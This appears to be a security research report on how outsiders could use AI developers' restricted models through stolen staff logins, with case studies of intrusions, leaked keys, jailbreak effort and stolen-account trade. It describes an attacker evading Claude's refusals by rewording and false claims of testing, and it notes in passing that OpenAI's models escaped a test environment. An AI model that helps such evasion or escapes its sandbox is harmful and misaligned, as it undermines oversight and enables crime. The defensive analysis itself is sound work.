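|---|---|---|
| Identity | 50% | 1% |
| Session | 40% | 1.25% |
| Role | 5% | 10% |
| Time | 50% | 1% |

The role attached to the stolen login matters most. A guarantee of the right role would multiply the group's chances by 20, while a guaranteed supply of working logins would only double them.

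The calculation so far assumes that the group stays in the account it first enters. If it also has a 20% chance of moving from an ordinary account to a suitable one, the role condition rises from 5% to 24% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), and the overall chance rises to 2.4%. Being able to move between accounts therefore helps this group more than a better source of logins would.

Repeated attempts also improve the attacker's chances. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of success, would have about a 39% chance of at least one success. But attempts against one company are not independent. If its systems reject sessions from unfamiliar machines, they may reject all hundred, and one detected attempt may lead the company to tighten security for everyone.

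The odds change if the attacker targets a particular researcher. Suppose there is only a 20% chance of getting that person's credential, but an 80% chance that the account has the right role. With the other numbers unchanged, the overall chance is 3.2%, and identity is now the hardest condition. If much stronger protection on the researcher's login also cuts the session's chance of success from 40% to 10%, the overall chance falls to 0.8% and session becomes the hardest condition.

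The role condition also depends on what the attacker wants. Few employees may need a helpful-only model, but a developer might let most of its staff use a new, more capable model before release. An attacker who wants that model for its ability and can tolerate its refusals might be able to reach it through 80% of staff accounts. In the original example, this would raise the chance of success from 0.5% to 8%.

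## How far have outsiders got into AI developers' staff accounts and internal systems?

In three publicly reported cases, outsiders got into staff accounts or internal systems at a leading AI developer. An intruder entered an internal discussion forum at OpenAI in early 2023. In July 2026 Hacktron, a three-person security startup, took over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. In October 2026 it emerged that another startup, Cathedral, had got into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems.

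There is no evidence that any of these intruders used an unrestricted model. But both startups were looking for flaws to report and say they limited what they touched, so a criminal with the same access might have gone further.

### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

*2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024) reported that a hacker got into an internal OpenAI chat forum in early 2023. OpenAI did not announce the intrusion, which became public in July 2024 after two people described it anonymously to The New York Times.

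It is not publicly known how the intruder got in or whose identity, if any, they used. A stolen login or a flaw in the forum's software would fit the known facts.

OpenAI's staff used the forum to discuss the company's products and technologies. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the intruder stole details about the design of OpenAI's technologies, but probably no training data, algorithms, results or customer data. Designs and algorithms are hard to separate here, since engineers can reveal a lot about how a model works without posting any code.

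According to Hollingworth, OpenAI's executives took comfort that the breach had not touched the systems that host its AI. If they were right, the intruder could not have sent prompts to a model from the forum. That limit mattered because staff already had GPT-4, and an intruder who reached an account with access to it in January or February 2023 could have used it before its release in March.

The forum could still have helped with a later attack. Staff conversations often show who works on which model, and an attacker needs to know this to choose whose login to steal.

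It is also unclear how OpenAI noticed the intruder and how long the access lasted. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not inform outside authorities. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI believed the intruder was a single person with no ties to a foreign power, and did not see the attack as a threat to national security.

The basis for that belief isn't public. Even if it is correct, it is not very reassuring, because it would mean that someone roughly like RAND's amateur or lone professional had got into an internal system at a leading AI developer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, warned that the intelligence services of adversaries such as China might be able to do the same. OpenAI later dismissed him, though a spokesperson told The New York Times that this had nothing to do with his memo.

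The public learned of the intrusion at OpenAI about 15 months after the company told its staff, and only because insiders talked. Other intrusions may have stayed secret, so the three known cases are a minimum.

### Hacktron and OpenAI's staff accounts, July 2026

Hacktron's intrusion is the best documented of the three because Hacktron published a timeline. *Hacking OpenAI* (Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, 2026) dates it to 25 July 2026, two days after the researchers began examining the software behind OpenAI's public help forum.

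Press reports give different dates from Hacktron's. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, puts the events in June. The Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), in *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), puts them in July, about a day later than Hacktron does. Hacktron's dates are the most reliable because they are first-hand and include times of day. June also cannot be right, because the reports agree that the researchers succeeded with Claude Opus 5 just after Anthropic released it, which was on the evening of 24 July according to Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*.

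| Time on 25 July (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | The researchers take control of the forum |
| 08:00–10:00 | They send OpenAI a first report |
| 13:30–15:30 | They use an employee's account to reach internal code, update the report and stop |
| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its part |

The forum runs on software from another company, Discourse. The researchers took control of the forum's server through a flaw in a component that processes images. Deutscher reports that the component's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but the fix had not reached the forum. Trent adds that the developers had not treated the change as a security fix, which may be why others overlooked it.

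Controlling a help forum would normally expose little beyond the forum itself. But people could log in to this one with their OpenAI accounts, and OpenAI had set up that single sign-on (SSO) incorrectly. The mistake let the researchers take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of anyone who had logged in to the forum, including OpenAI's employees. (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.) The account owners did not have to click on or approve anything.

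Training staff to recognise phishing would not have helped, because the researchers did not need to deceive any of them. A one-time code at login might not have helped either, if the researchers were reusing logins that employees had already completed. Trent reports Hacktron's view that the fault lay in OpenAI's SSO, not in Discourse's software. If so, an attacker who took over any other service that used the same login could have done the same.

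The researchers compromised several employees' accounts. One employee had connected Codex to GitHub, where OpenAI keeps its code, and the researchers used that connection to get into the company's main internal repository. They opened one pull request there, a proposed code change that colleagues can review before accepting. The change was harmless and, according to Trent, affected only a README, a file of explanatory text.

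Deutscher cites sources who told the Wall Street Journal that the repository contains OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". People familiar with OpenAI's systems told Yicai (第一财经) that it does not contain model weights. A thief with access to it could have taken research ideas and software, but not a model.

The researchers say that, as well as the repository, they could in theory have reached the many services that employees can connect to ChatGPT and Codex, such as Slack and email. Deutscher also reports that the same SSO system controls staff access to sensitive internal systems. The researchers demonstrated the flaw only on ChatGPT and Codex accounts, so it is unclear whether it would have given direct access to those systems.

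One account could expose a lot of code because OpenAI keeps many projects in a single repository, known as a monorepo. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that GitHub grants read access to a whole repository at a time. A company can require reviews of code changes, which limits what an intruder can alter but not what they can see. Erik Avakian, a former head of information security for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that coding agents can navigate a codebase much faster than a human attacker. An intruder looking for a route from an ordinary account to an unrestricted model could use the employee's own coding agent to search for it.

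Accounts differ on whether the researchers read any of OpenAI's code. Plumb reports that they did not. OpenAI's review, as described by 第一财经, found that they had read a limited amount of code and of information about private repositories. Both accounts could be true if Codex opened a few files to prepare the change and the researchers did not look at them. OpenAI and Hacktron agree that nobody copied the codebase.

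No source establishes whether the hijacked accounts could use internal or unrestricted models. The researchers' post gives GitHub, Slack and email as examples of what the accounts could reach, and doesn't mention internal models. Plumb reports that the researchers did not test how much further they could go.

They did, however, get a model to work for them through a staff account, since Codex, which opened the pull request, runs on a model. It is unclear which model Codex was using. If it was the one that customers use, an intruder could have gained code and documents from the account but no better answers than a customer gets. If OpenAI lets employees try unreleased models in their ordinary accounts, an intruder might have been able to use those too in the same session. Helpful-only models seem less likely to be available there if OpenAI, like Anthropic, keeps them for particular research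 tasks.

There is no sign that OpenAI noticed the intrusion before Hacktron reported it. Hacktron's researchers also contacted friends at OpenAI directly. According to Trent, Hacktron later looked for related image flaws at other companies by sending thousands of malformed images, which crashed the software that processed them. Trent reports that Hacktron says only Shopify noticed.

OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after the first report. OpenAI also restricted what forum logins could do and cancelled the affected tokens and sessions, according to 第一财经. Discourse had its own fix ready two days later.

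The company closed the route 14 hours after learning of the flaw, which is fast. But the researchers had been in the forum for about three hours before they reported it, so the route was open to them for about 17 hours. An intruder who did not report the flaw could have kept the access for longer.

OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 on 1 September. It specified that the money was for the flaw in its own login system, because its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, excluded tests on the forum. 第一财经 is therefore too generous in describing the whole exercise as authorised testing. Trent objects to the amount, arguing that a hostile buyer would have paid far more for the same access, but his figures, as high as $100 million, are guesses.

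Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that the company temporarily moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work and fixed some serious problems as a result, according to 第一财经. Hacktron's report may not have been the main reason for the move, because OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment that month. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman writes that OpenAI now uses its models to look continuously for accounts with too many permissions and for "unintentional trust boundaries". The link between forum logins and staff accounts seems to be a good example of such a boundary.

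### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems, October 2026

Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools to companies and the government, says it broke into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours. Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a US government cost-cutting body, founded the company. The most detailed account of the claimed intrusion is *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It summarises reporting by The Washington Post, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's own report.

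Working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, Cathedral set AI agents to look for a way into the company, and they found one in less than 12 hours. Cathedral used flaws in another company's business software, which Anthropic and other firms use for administration and sales. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) and *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also trace the entry to third-party software.

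The 12 hours probably exclude much of the work. Anthropic told the Post that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into software Anthropic wrote itself, before turning to commercial tools. This is some evidence that Anthropic protects its own software better than it controls its suppliers' products. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, and a state could attempt much more than one startup did in a few days.

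凤凰网 does not report that Cathedral took over any employee's account. Business software often has its own credentials for the systems it connects to, as the Drift chatbot did for customer records at Salesforce. Cathedral may have used such credentials instead of an employee's login.

Cathedral saw meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, HR and IT systems. These held business contact details for some customers and partners, as well as basic records of user accounts.

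Most of this would be of little direct use to someone who wants a model. The Slack conversations could be more helpful, for the same reason as OpenAI's forum in 2023. The IT systems might matter most, because IT departments often manage employees' logins and permissions. However, Anthropic has said little about which parts of them Cathedral entered.

Anthropic says Cathedral did not gain access to customers' messages to its models, the models' answers, the code of its AI systems or any model weights.

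Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day. That is a better result than OpenAI appears to have had in July. But the monitoring seems to have missed some of the activity, and without knowing what it missed, it is hard to judge how well it would work against someone trying to hide.

Anthropic closed the route and switched off the business software until the supplier confirmed a fix. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It also told federal officials, which OpenAI had not done in 2023.

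The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. In its draft, Cathedral says it should be a warning to American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary office software were enough to endanger one of the country's most advanced organisations. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating what the intrusion means for national security, breaking some of the bounty programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral maintains that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

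Cathedral and Anthropic both have an interest in how serious the attack appears. Cathedral sells protection against such attacks, and Anthropic would like its customers to think the damage was small. If Anthropic is right about the undisclosed activity, Cathedral's report is also an incomplete record of what Cathedral reached.

The Post asked Alex Stamos to review the report. He is chief information security officer at Cognition, an AI company, and a former director of the Stanford Internet Observatory. He concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. In his view, outside applications that connect to a company's systems are a hard problem for everyone, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His assessment is the closest to an independent one, although it rests partly on Cathedral's own account.

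### Which conditions did the intruders meet?

The table sets the three cases against the four conditions for stolen access: identity, session, role and time.

| Condition | OpenAI forum, 2023 | Hacktron at OpenAI, 2026 | Cathedral at Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unknown | Several employees' accounts | Unknown, perhaps the software's own credentials |
| Session | Access to the forum | Worked in ChatGPT, Codex and GitHub | Access to parts of sales, HR and IT systems |
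| Role | No known access to a model | Codex, running an unknown model | No known access to a model |
| Time | Unknown | About two hours in staff accounts, then the researchers stopped | Anthropic cut off access the day it flagged the activity |

Hacktron's case is the clearest evidence that outsiders can meet the first two conditions. It also shows that doing so can take much less time and money than the defences around a model would suggest. Three people went from examining the forum to reaching internal code in under 72 hours, although they had been studying AI companies for some months. Trent puts the AI costs of Hacktron's wider search for image flaws at under $3,000. Leaving aside the researchers' own time and skill, that is closer to the budget RAND assigns to its lone professional than to the $1 million it assigns to its crime group.

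In both 2026 cases, the intruders got in through a supplier's software and did not need to trick an employee. This fits Verizon's finding that third parties are involved in almost half of breaches. Even if a developer closely guards the logins of researchers with the most sensitive access, intruders may be able to reach other accounts through a help forum or a sales tool.

Hacktron's access also bears on the role condition, even though the researchers never tested it. A thief who buys one stolen login has to hope that it belongs to the right person, whereas a flaw that exposes every employee who has visited a forum offers a choice. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that 5% of staff accounts can use a helpful-only model. If an intruder can take over *n* staff accounts, and each has the same independent chance of being suitable, the chance that at least one is suitable is:

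P(at least one suitable account) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance is 5% with one account, about 40% with ten and about 92% with fifty. The real figures could be much lower. Employees who use a help forum may mostly work in support or developer relations, and the researchers with access to helpful-only models may never have logged in to it. These models might also need a separate login that the forum flaw didn't affect. Still, the calculation suggests that a flaw in shared login systems could be more useful to an intruder than a large supply of unrelated passwords.

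The cases can't show how likely any of the conditions is, because companies rarely publish failed attempts. The failed attempts recorded here were made by intruders who eventually got in. Hacktron's first attempts to exploit the forum's image flaw failed, and Cathedral spent several days on Anthropic's own software without success.

There is least evidence about how long intruders can keep their access. No intruder is known to have kept access to a staff account at an AI developer for the weeks that a long project might require. Hacktron chose to leave after two hours. Anthropic cut Cathedral off, which suggests a longer stay would have been difficult there, at least for an intruder as conspicuous as Cathedral's agents.

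The companies also did not say, in their public statements as reported, whether the intruders could have sent a prompt to an internal model. Anthropic ruled out access to weights, the code of its AI systems and customers' conversations, and OpenAI's review dealt with code. Those are the right things to check after a theft, but an intruder can use a model without taking any of them.

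## Has anyone used a restricted model without permission and without its weights?

Bloomberg reported that in April 2026 a small online group used Claude Mythos Preview without permission through a contractor's access, when Anthropic was offering the model only to selected organisations. In 2025, two leaked keys would have let strangers use dozens of xAI's private models, though there is no report that anyone did. Criminals regularly steal access to models that are on public sale, and some use it to run attacks.

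There is no public case of an outsider using a hijacked staff account to prompt a helpful-only model. A restricted model is one the developer keeps from the public. It may still refuse harmful requests and run behind classifiers, so someone who gains access to one doesn't necessarily have an unrestricted model.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

The story first appeared on 21 April in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter and documents that Bloomberg had seen. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, so it is unlikely to be a false boast.

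Anthropic did not confirm the access. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised use "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

The users belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord. The channel's members look for information about unreleased AI models, partly with bots that search GitHub and other sites, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. One member did contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them for that purpose.

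The group misused access that came from one supplier, but they still had to find Mythos. Tymoteusz, a user of the forum LessWrong, quotes Bloomberg's explanation that they guessed the model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. A data breach at another supplier, Mercor, had exposed that format. Mercor is an AI training startup that works with several leading developers.

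If the group had to guess the location, probably nobody had told the contractor to work on Mythos. The endpoint seems to have accepted the contractor's credentials anyway. This would be a failure at the role condition, because the account had permission to use more models than its owner's work required. The Decoder reports that Bloomberg's source also said the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models. That would fit an overly broad permission, but the claim depends on the source's word.

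The group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it and used it regularly from then on. Fortune (2026) wrote on 23 April, citing the earlier reporting, that the group still had access. Since the announcement was also in April, the group had been using the model for at most three weeks when Bloomberg published its story. It is unclear when Anthropic ended the group's access.

Anthropic's statement refers to a report of unauthorised access, which suggests that the company learned of the problem from journalists and not from its own monitoring. The group gave monitors little to notice because it built simple websites and avoided cyberattacks, and an evaluator's account might be expected to send odd prompts anyway. Someone who used the same access to write attack code might have been caught sooner.

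It is least certain which safeguards were on. Anthropic had both an ordinary and a limited-refusal version of Mythos Preview, and the contractor was an evaluator, so the group may have reached a model with some safeguards missing. Any version would build a simple website, so a request for one wouldn't show whether safeguards were missing.

The contractor apparently shared the access willingly, and so resembles a malicious insider more than a victim of theft. Checks for a stolen password or an infected computer would not have helped much. The other members were outsiders using access that Anthropic had not given them, much like someone who buys an employee's login.

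Restricting a model to partners also leaves many people with some way to reach it. Fortune reported that 40 companies had access to Mythos. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune he was not surprised that the model had leaked so quickly.

### xAI's leaked keys, 2025

The nearest public example of an exposed staff credential comes from Elon Musk's xAI. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported on 1 May that a member of xAI's technical staff had left an access key in code on GitHub. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys had publicised the leak on LinkedIn. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked keys, then found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models.

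Some of these models were unreleased versions of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Others seemed to be trained on data from Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla, and one was named "tweet-rejector". An outsider could have learned something about xAI's plans, or perhaps extracted private company information, by asking the models questions. But many may have been worse than the public Grok at anything outside their narrow task.

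GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. xAI told GitGuardian to report the problem through its bug bounty programme. A few hours later, the code containing the key disappeared from GitHub.

KrebsOnSecurity (2025) described a second leak. On 13 July, Marko Elez, an employee of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting body, published a program containing an xAI key on GitHub. Caturegli said the key gave access to at least 52 models. The newest was "grok-4-0709", created four days before the leak.

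Elez removed the code soon after Caturegli emailed him, but the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published its article on 14 July. It was usable for at least a day after the leak, and it is unclear how much longer. Anyone who had copied it could have kept using it until xAI switched it off.

Elez had worked for several of Musk's companies before he joined the government, which might explain why he had the key. KrebsOnSecurity's July article also describes the person behind the first leak as a DOGE employee, but its May article calls that person an xAI employee. Both could be true if that person, like Elez, had moved from one of Musk's companies to DOGE.

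Nobody has reported misuse of either key. That is weak evidence that nobody misused them, particularly the first one. GitGuardian told xAI that the first key worked with its owner's identity, so a stranger's prompts might have looked like the employee's own. xAI did not respond to KrebsOnSecurity's questions about the first leak.

Anyone who found these keys would have met the identity and session conditions without deceiving an employee or breaking into a server. The first key also met part of the role condition, since it gave access to models that the public could not use. It is unknown whether any of those models lacked refusals or classifiers. Their names aren't enough to tell, because a development version can have any mixture of safeguards.

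### The trade in stolen accounts

Most stolen access to AI is to models that anyone could pay for. Sysdig, a cloud security company, named this crime "LLMjacking" in 2024, after large language models (LLMs).

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes thieves who stole a company's cloud credentials and checked which AI services they could use with them. Their software could test credentials for ten services, including Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's. The thieves also checked whether the victim kept records of prompts and answers, and a tool linked to the attack was designed to avoid accounts with such records.

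They seemed to want to resell the access and leave the victim with the bill. Brucato estimated a worst case of about $46,000 a day for Claude 2, a model of that period. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and the estimate assumes that thieves use the maximum of 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions, at an average of $0.016 per thousand:

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

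This figure is an upper limit, not a recorded loss. The thieves ran no real prompts while checking the credentials. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported that such attacks had become much more popular, judging by the number Sysdig had seen and victims' posts on social media.

By 2026 there was an organised trade in stolen AI access. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), several criminal groups had come to focus solely on obtaining AI accounts. They often sell access through brokers to fraudulent resellers, who replace each stolen key once its allowance runs out. Most of the keys come from customers who accidentally leave them in apps, websites or public code. A stolen key can be resold or used for free computing, and it also hides the attacker, because the activity appears under the owner's name.

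The supply of stolen logins is large, though nobody has published a good estimate of its total size. Okta, where Kirk works, found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them set by OpenAI, in a collection of infostealer data released on 2 August 2026. A thief may be able to reuse such a token without decrypting it. Counting both encrypted and unencrypted tokens, 1,843 had not expired when the data came out, though some of those may have been for services other than AI.

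Okta's researchers also found more than half a dozen services advertising illegal access to AI models. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes the best documented one. The service advertises Claude Opus 4.8 and three older models, and attributes its low prices to the free credit that Amazon's cloud service gives new accounts. Illicit access can therefore be sold cheaply without using stolen accounts, so the number of such services is a poor measure of account theft.

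For someone who wants help with a serious crime, buying access could be riskier than stealing it. Buyers can't be sure what they are getting. Anthropic describes one reseller whose customers were paying for Claude but getting answers from a different model, while the reseller's software stole their credentials. The operator of Poison Claude can read everything its customers type.

Poison Claude sells access to ordinary commercial models. A broker who found a login for an internal model might keep it private or sell it to a single buyer, so such logins might be for sale without appearing in public advertisements.

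### Attacks run on stolen Claude access

The most detailed record of what a thief did with a stolen AI account comes from *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the security research group OALABS. In June 2026, a friend of the group discovered that an intruder was using their server to attack companies. Before cleaning the machine, the friend copied the intruder's working folder, which contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, including the prompts and the models' reasoning.

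The copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer who used it to design websites. The intruder broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied everything on it to another machine two weeks later. This gave the intruder the developer's login and the program that sends prompts to Claude, but the model's weights stayed with Anthropic. The folder containing this copy also held copies stolen from other people, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), so this was probably the intruder's usual method.

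The intruder breached at least 14 companies. Many of the prompts were vague, and Claude did the technical work, such as finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and collecting data. The intruder doesn't seem to have been an expert, and at one point asked Claude to edit a CV that included their full name. It's unclear from the logs whether they made any money.

The safeguards were on but stopped little. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one. In most cases the intruder got past these flags by rewording the request and claiming it was for authorised security testing. Objections were most common when the intruder asked how to profit from stolen data, which a genuine tester would have little reason to do.

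Compared with an honest subscription, the theft mainly saved money and disguised who was using the model.

Anthropic's September report adds evidence on how long stolen access can last. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The attacker switched between keys, so no single key had to last the whole month. In another case, suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

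Both periods are long enough for a project that needs hundreds of answers. But the keys belonged to customers, and a developer might notice strange activity on an employee's account sooner than a customer would notice it on a bill. The first xAI key suggests that this doesn't always happen.

One criminal group deliberately tried to get access to a restricted model. Anthropic calls it GTG-50020 and describes it as Russian-speaking and motivated by money. The group had previously attacked hotel booking and financial companies. It then stole keys for several AI providers from a company that ran automated AI evaluations, and attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated aim was to use a Claude model before its release. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and Anthropic says all of them failed.

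An experienced criminal group therefore failed at something that a few hobbyists had reportedly managed. The hobbyists may have succeeded because one of them was a contractor, whose permission gave them most of the access they needed. Anthropic might also have tightened its controls after the Mythos story, if GTG-50020's attempts came later. Anthropic can see attempts on its own systems more easily than misuse at a supplier, so its statement that nobody in this group succeeded is stronger evidence about its own systems than about its suppliers'.

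### What each case lacked

The table compares these cases with a hijacked staff account that has access to a helpful-only model.

| Case | Whose access | Models within reach | Refusals and classifiers | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | An evaluation contractor's, apparently shared | Mythos Preview, perhaps other unreleased models | Unknown | Simple websites |
| First xAI key, March–April 2025 | An xAI employee's | At least 60 private or specially trained models | Unknown | None reported |
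| Second xAI key, July 2025 | A US government employee's | At least 52 models | Unknown | None reported |
| OALABS case, 2026 | A software developer's | Claude Opus 4.5, on public sale | On, but easy to get past | Breaches of at least 14 companies |
| Hacktivist, spring 2026 | Anthropic customers' | Claude models on public sale | Probably on | A month of attacks |

The first xAI key is the closest match to a staff login, because it belonged to an employee and gave access to internal models. But there is no sign that an outsider used it, or that any of the models was helpful-only. In the Mythos case, people used a restricted model without permission, but they did not hijack a staff account to do it. Hacktron's researchers took over staff accounts at OpenAI, but are not known to have reached a restricted model.

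Every step of this route except the last has happened somewhere. Outsiders have taken over staff accounts, used a restricted model for days or weeks, and used stolen access to carry out real attacks. The last step, in which an intruder prompts a model known to lack refusal training, does not appear in any public case.

The absence of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened, because such a case isn't likely to come to light. The Mythos group and the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI each became public because someone talked to a journalist. The OALABS intruder was exposed because they kept the logs on someone else's server. A thief who quietly used a researcher's account might leave only a record of prompts that looked like the researcher's work.

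Suppose, for illustration, that each such intrusion had a 20% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that none had become public would be about 51% (0.8³) after three intrusions and about 1% after twenty. On that assumption, the public record is good evidence against frequent use of this route but weak evidence on whether it has been used once or twice.

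## What would an intruder gain over a jailbreak or an open-weight model?

For most harmful requests, an intruder would gain little. Someone who wants help with an ordinary cyberattack can already get it from a public model, or from an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. A stolen staff login adds most when it gives access to a model clearly stronger than anything outside the company, or when the public safeguards on a subject are hard to bypass, as they are for biological weapons.

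The gain is the difference between the stolen model and whatever the attacker could have used instead:

Gain = value of stolen access − value of the best alternative

The main alternatives to stealing a staff login are jailbreaking a public model, retraining an open-weight model so that it stops refusing, and lying to get the reduced safeguards that developers offer to vetted customers. An attacker needs only one of these to work.

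### Jailbreaking a public model

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has some of the best measurements of how hard jailbreaking is. The institute's experts posed as attackers and looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request. They found one for every system they tested. The results cover models released up to October 2025.

One comparison tested two leading models released six months apart. On the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak. On the later one, an expert had to invent a new jailbreak, which took more than 7 hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which is among the uses that companies guard against most heavily. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

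Two models are too few to establish a trend, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent models. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

Stealing a login appears to take much longer than even 7 hours. In the earlier worked example, a group that would take any staff login succeeded about once in 200 attempts. If each attempt takes an hour and the attempts are independent, that is about 200 hours of work on average. Targeting a particular researcher, with a 3.2% chance of success per attempt, would still take about 31 attempts on average.

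The 7-hour figure doesn't include any work needed afterwards, though. UK AISI tested in partnership with the companies, so its experts presumably didn't have to worry about bans. A real attacker may have to replace banned accounts and find another jailbreak once the developer fixes the first, so the effort grows with the length of the project.

A good jailbreak does little to reduce the quality of a model's answers. UK AISI found that the forbidden information it extracted with universal jailbreaks was nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between a helpful-only model and a safeguarded one.

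System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, are of limited use for estimating what an intruder would gain, because developers often measure dangerous abilities with safeguards off. OpenAI, for example, estimates its models' maximum hacking ability without the classifiers it runs in production. Such a score describes what an intruder could do with an unrestricted model, but working out what the safeguards withhold would require running the same test with them on.

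### Retraining an open-weight model

An open-weight model suits an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because it can run on the attacker's own machine, where no AI company sees the prompts. According to UK AISI, basic techniques can cheaply remove the model's refusals, and the user can switch off any separate monitoring. The developer can't fix weaknesses in copies that people have already downloaded.

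The main disadvantage of open-weight models is that they are less capable than the best closed ones. UK AISI, drawing on external data, put the gap at four to eight months in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, cites a newer estimate of hacking ability from UK AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities. They placed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out four to seven months before it. But Epoch AI says Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seem to break the trend, so open-weight models may take longer to catch up with them.

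Semafor describes open-weight models as nearly as capable as frontier products. That description is more accurate when they are compared with Opus 4.6 than with Mythos.

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was investigating a break-in to its own systems and gave leading commercial models large volumes of real attack commands to analyse. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face switched to its own copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which helped it work out what had happened (simonw, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). An attacker whose requests were blocked could also switch to GLM-5.2.

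### Lying to get vetted access

Developers relax safeguards for customers with a legitimate need, and an attacker could pose as one. gu-log's *GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026) highlights that model's ability to analyse compiled programs without their source code. This adds to what the public can get, since SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* lists scanning compiled programs for flaws among the tasks Anthropic blocks in Claude Opus 5, a model on general sale.

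A model available through vetted access can also be nearly as capable as a restricted one. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5 Cyber matched Mythos in outside tests of finding bugs and writing programs to exploit them.

No public case is known of an attacker getting this kind of access by fraud, so any estimate of its success rate is a guess. gu-log suggested in April that OpenAI had not yet decided whether self-taught bug hunters counted as qualified professionals. A loose definition would help impostors as well as honest amateurs. Similar frauds work elsewhere. The North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's cases typically get hired under false identities. An impostor among Anthropic's contractors could have benefited from the mislabelled traffic that ran without biological filters.

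A fraudster has to give the developer an identity and a purpose, and the developer can check later requests against both. The access is also narrow, so a customer approved for cyber work would probably still face the biological classifiers.

The table compares these options with a stolen login that opens a current helpful-only model.

| Option | Capability | Reliability | Cost | Risk of being caught |
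|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken public model | Best public model | Can stop working when the developer fixes it | Minutes to many hours of expert time | Moderate, since the developer sees the prompts |
| Retrained open-weight model | Months behind, sometimes more | Nobody can switch it off | Cheap to retrain, but needs hardware | Low while using the model |
| Vetted access by fraud | Sometimes level with restricted models | Good within the approved subject | A convincing false identity | High if anyone checks the identity |
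| Stolen staff login | Sometimes the strongest model anywhere | Good until the session ends | Probably many failed attempts | High during the break-in, uncertain afterwards |

### Cyberattacks

Stolen access adds least to ordinary cybercrime. The intruder in the OALABS logs breached at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 while its safeguards were on. GLM-5.2 now offers roughly the same hacking ability with no provider monitoring its use.

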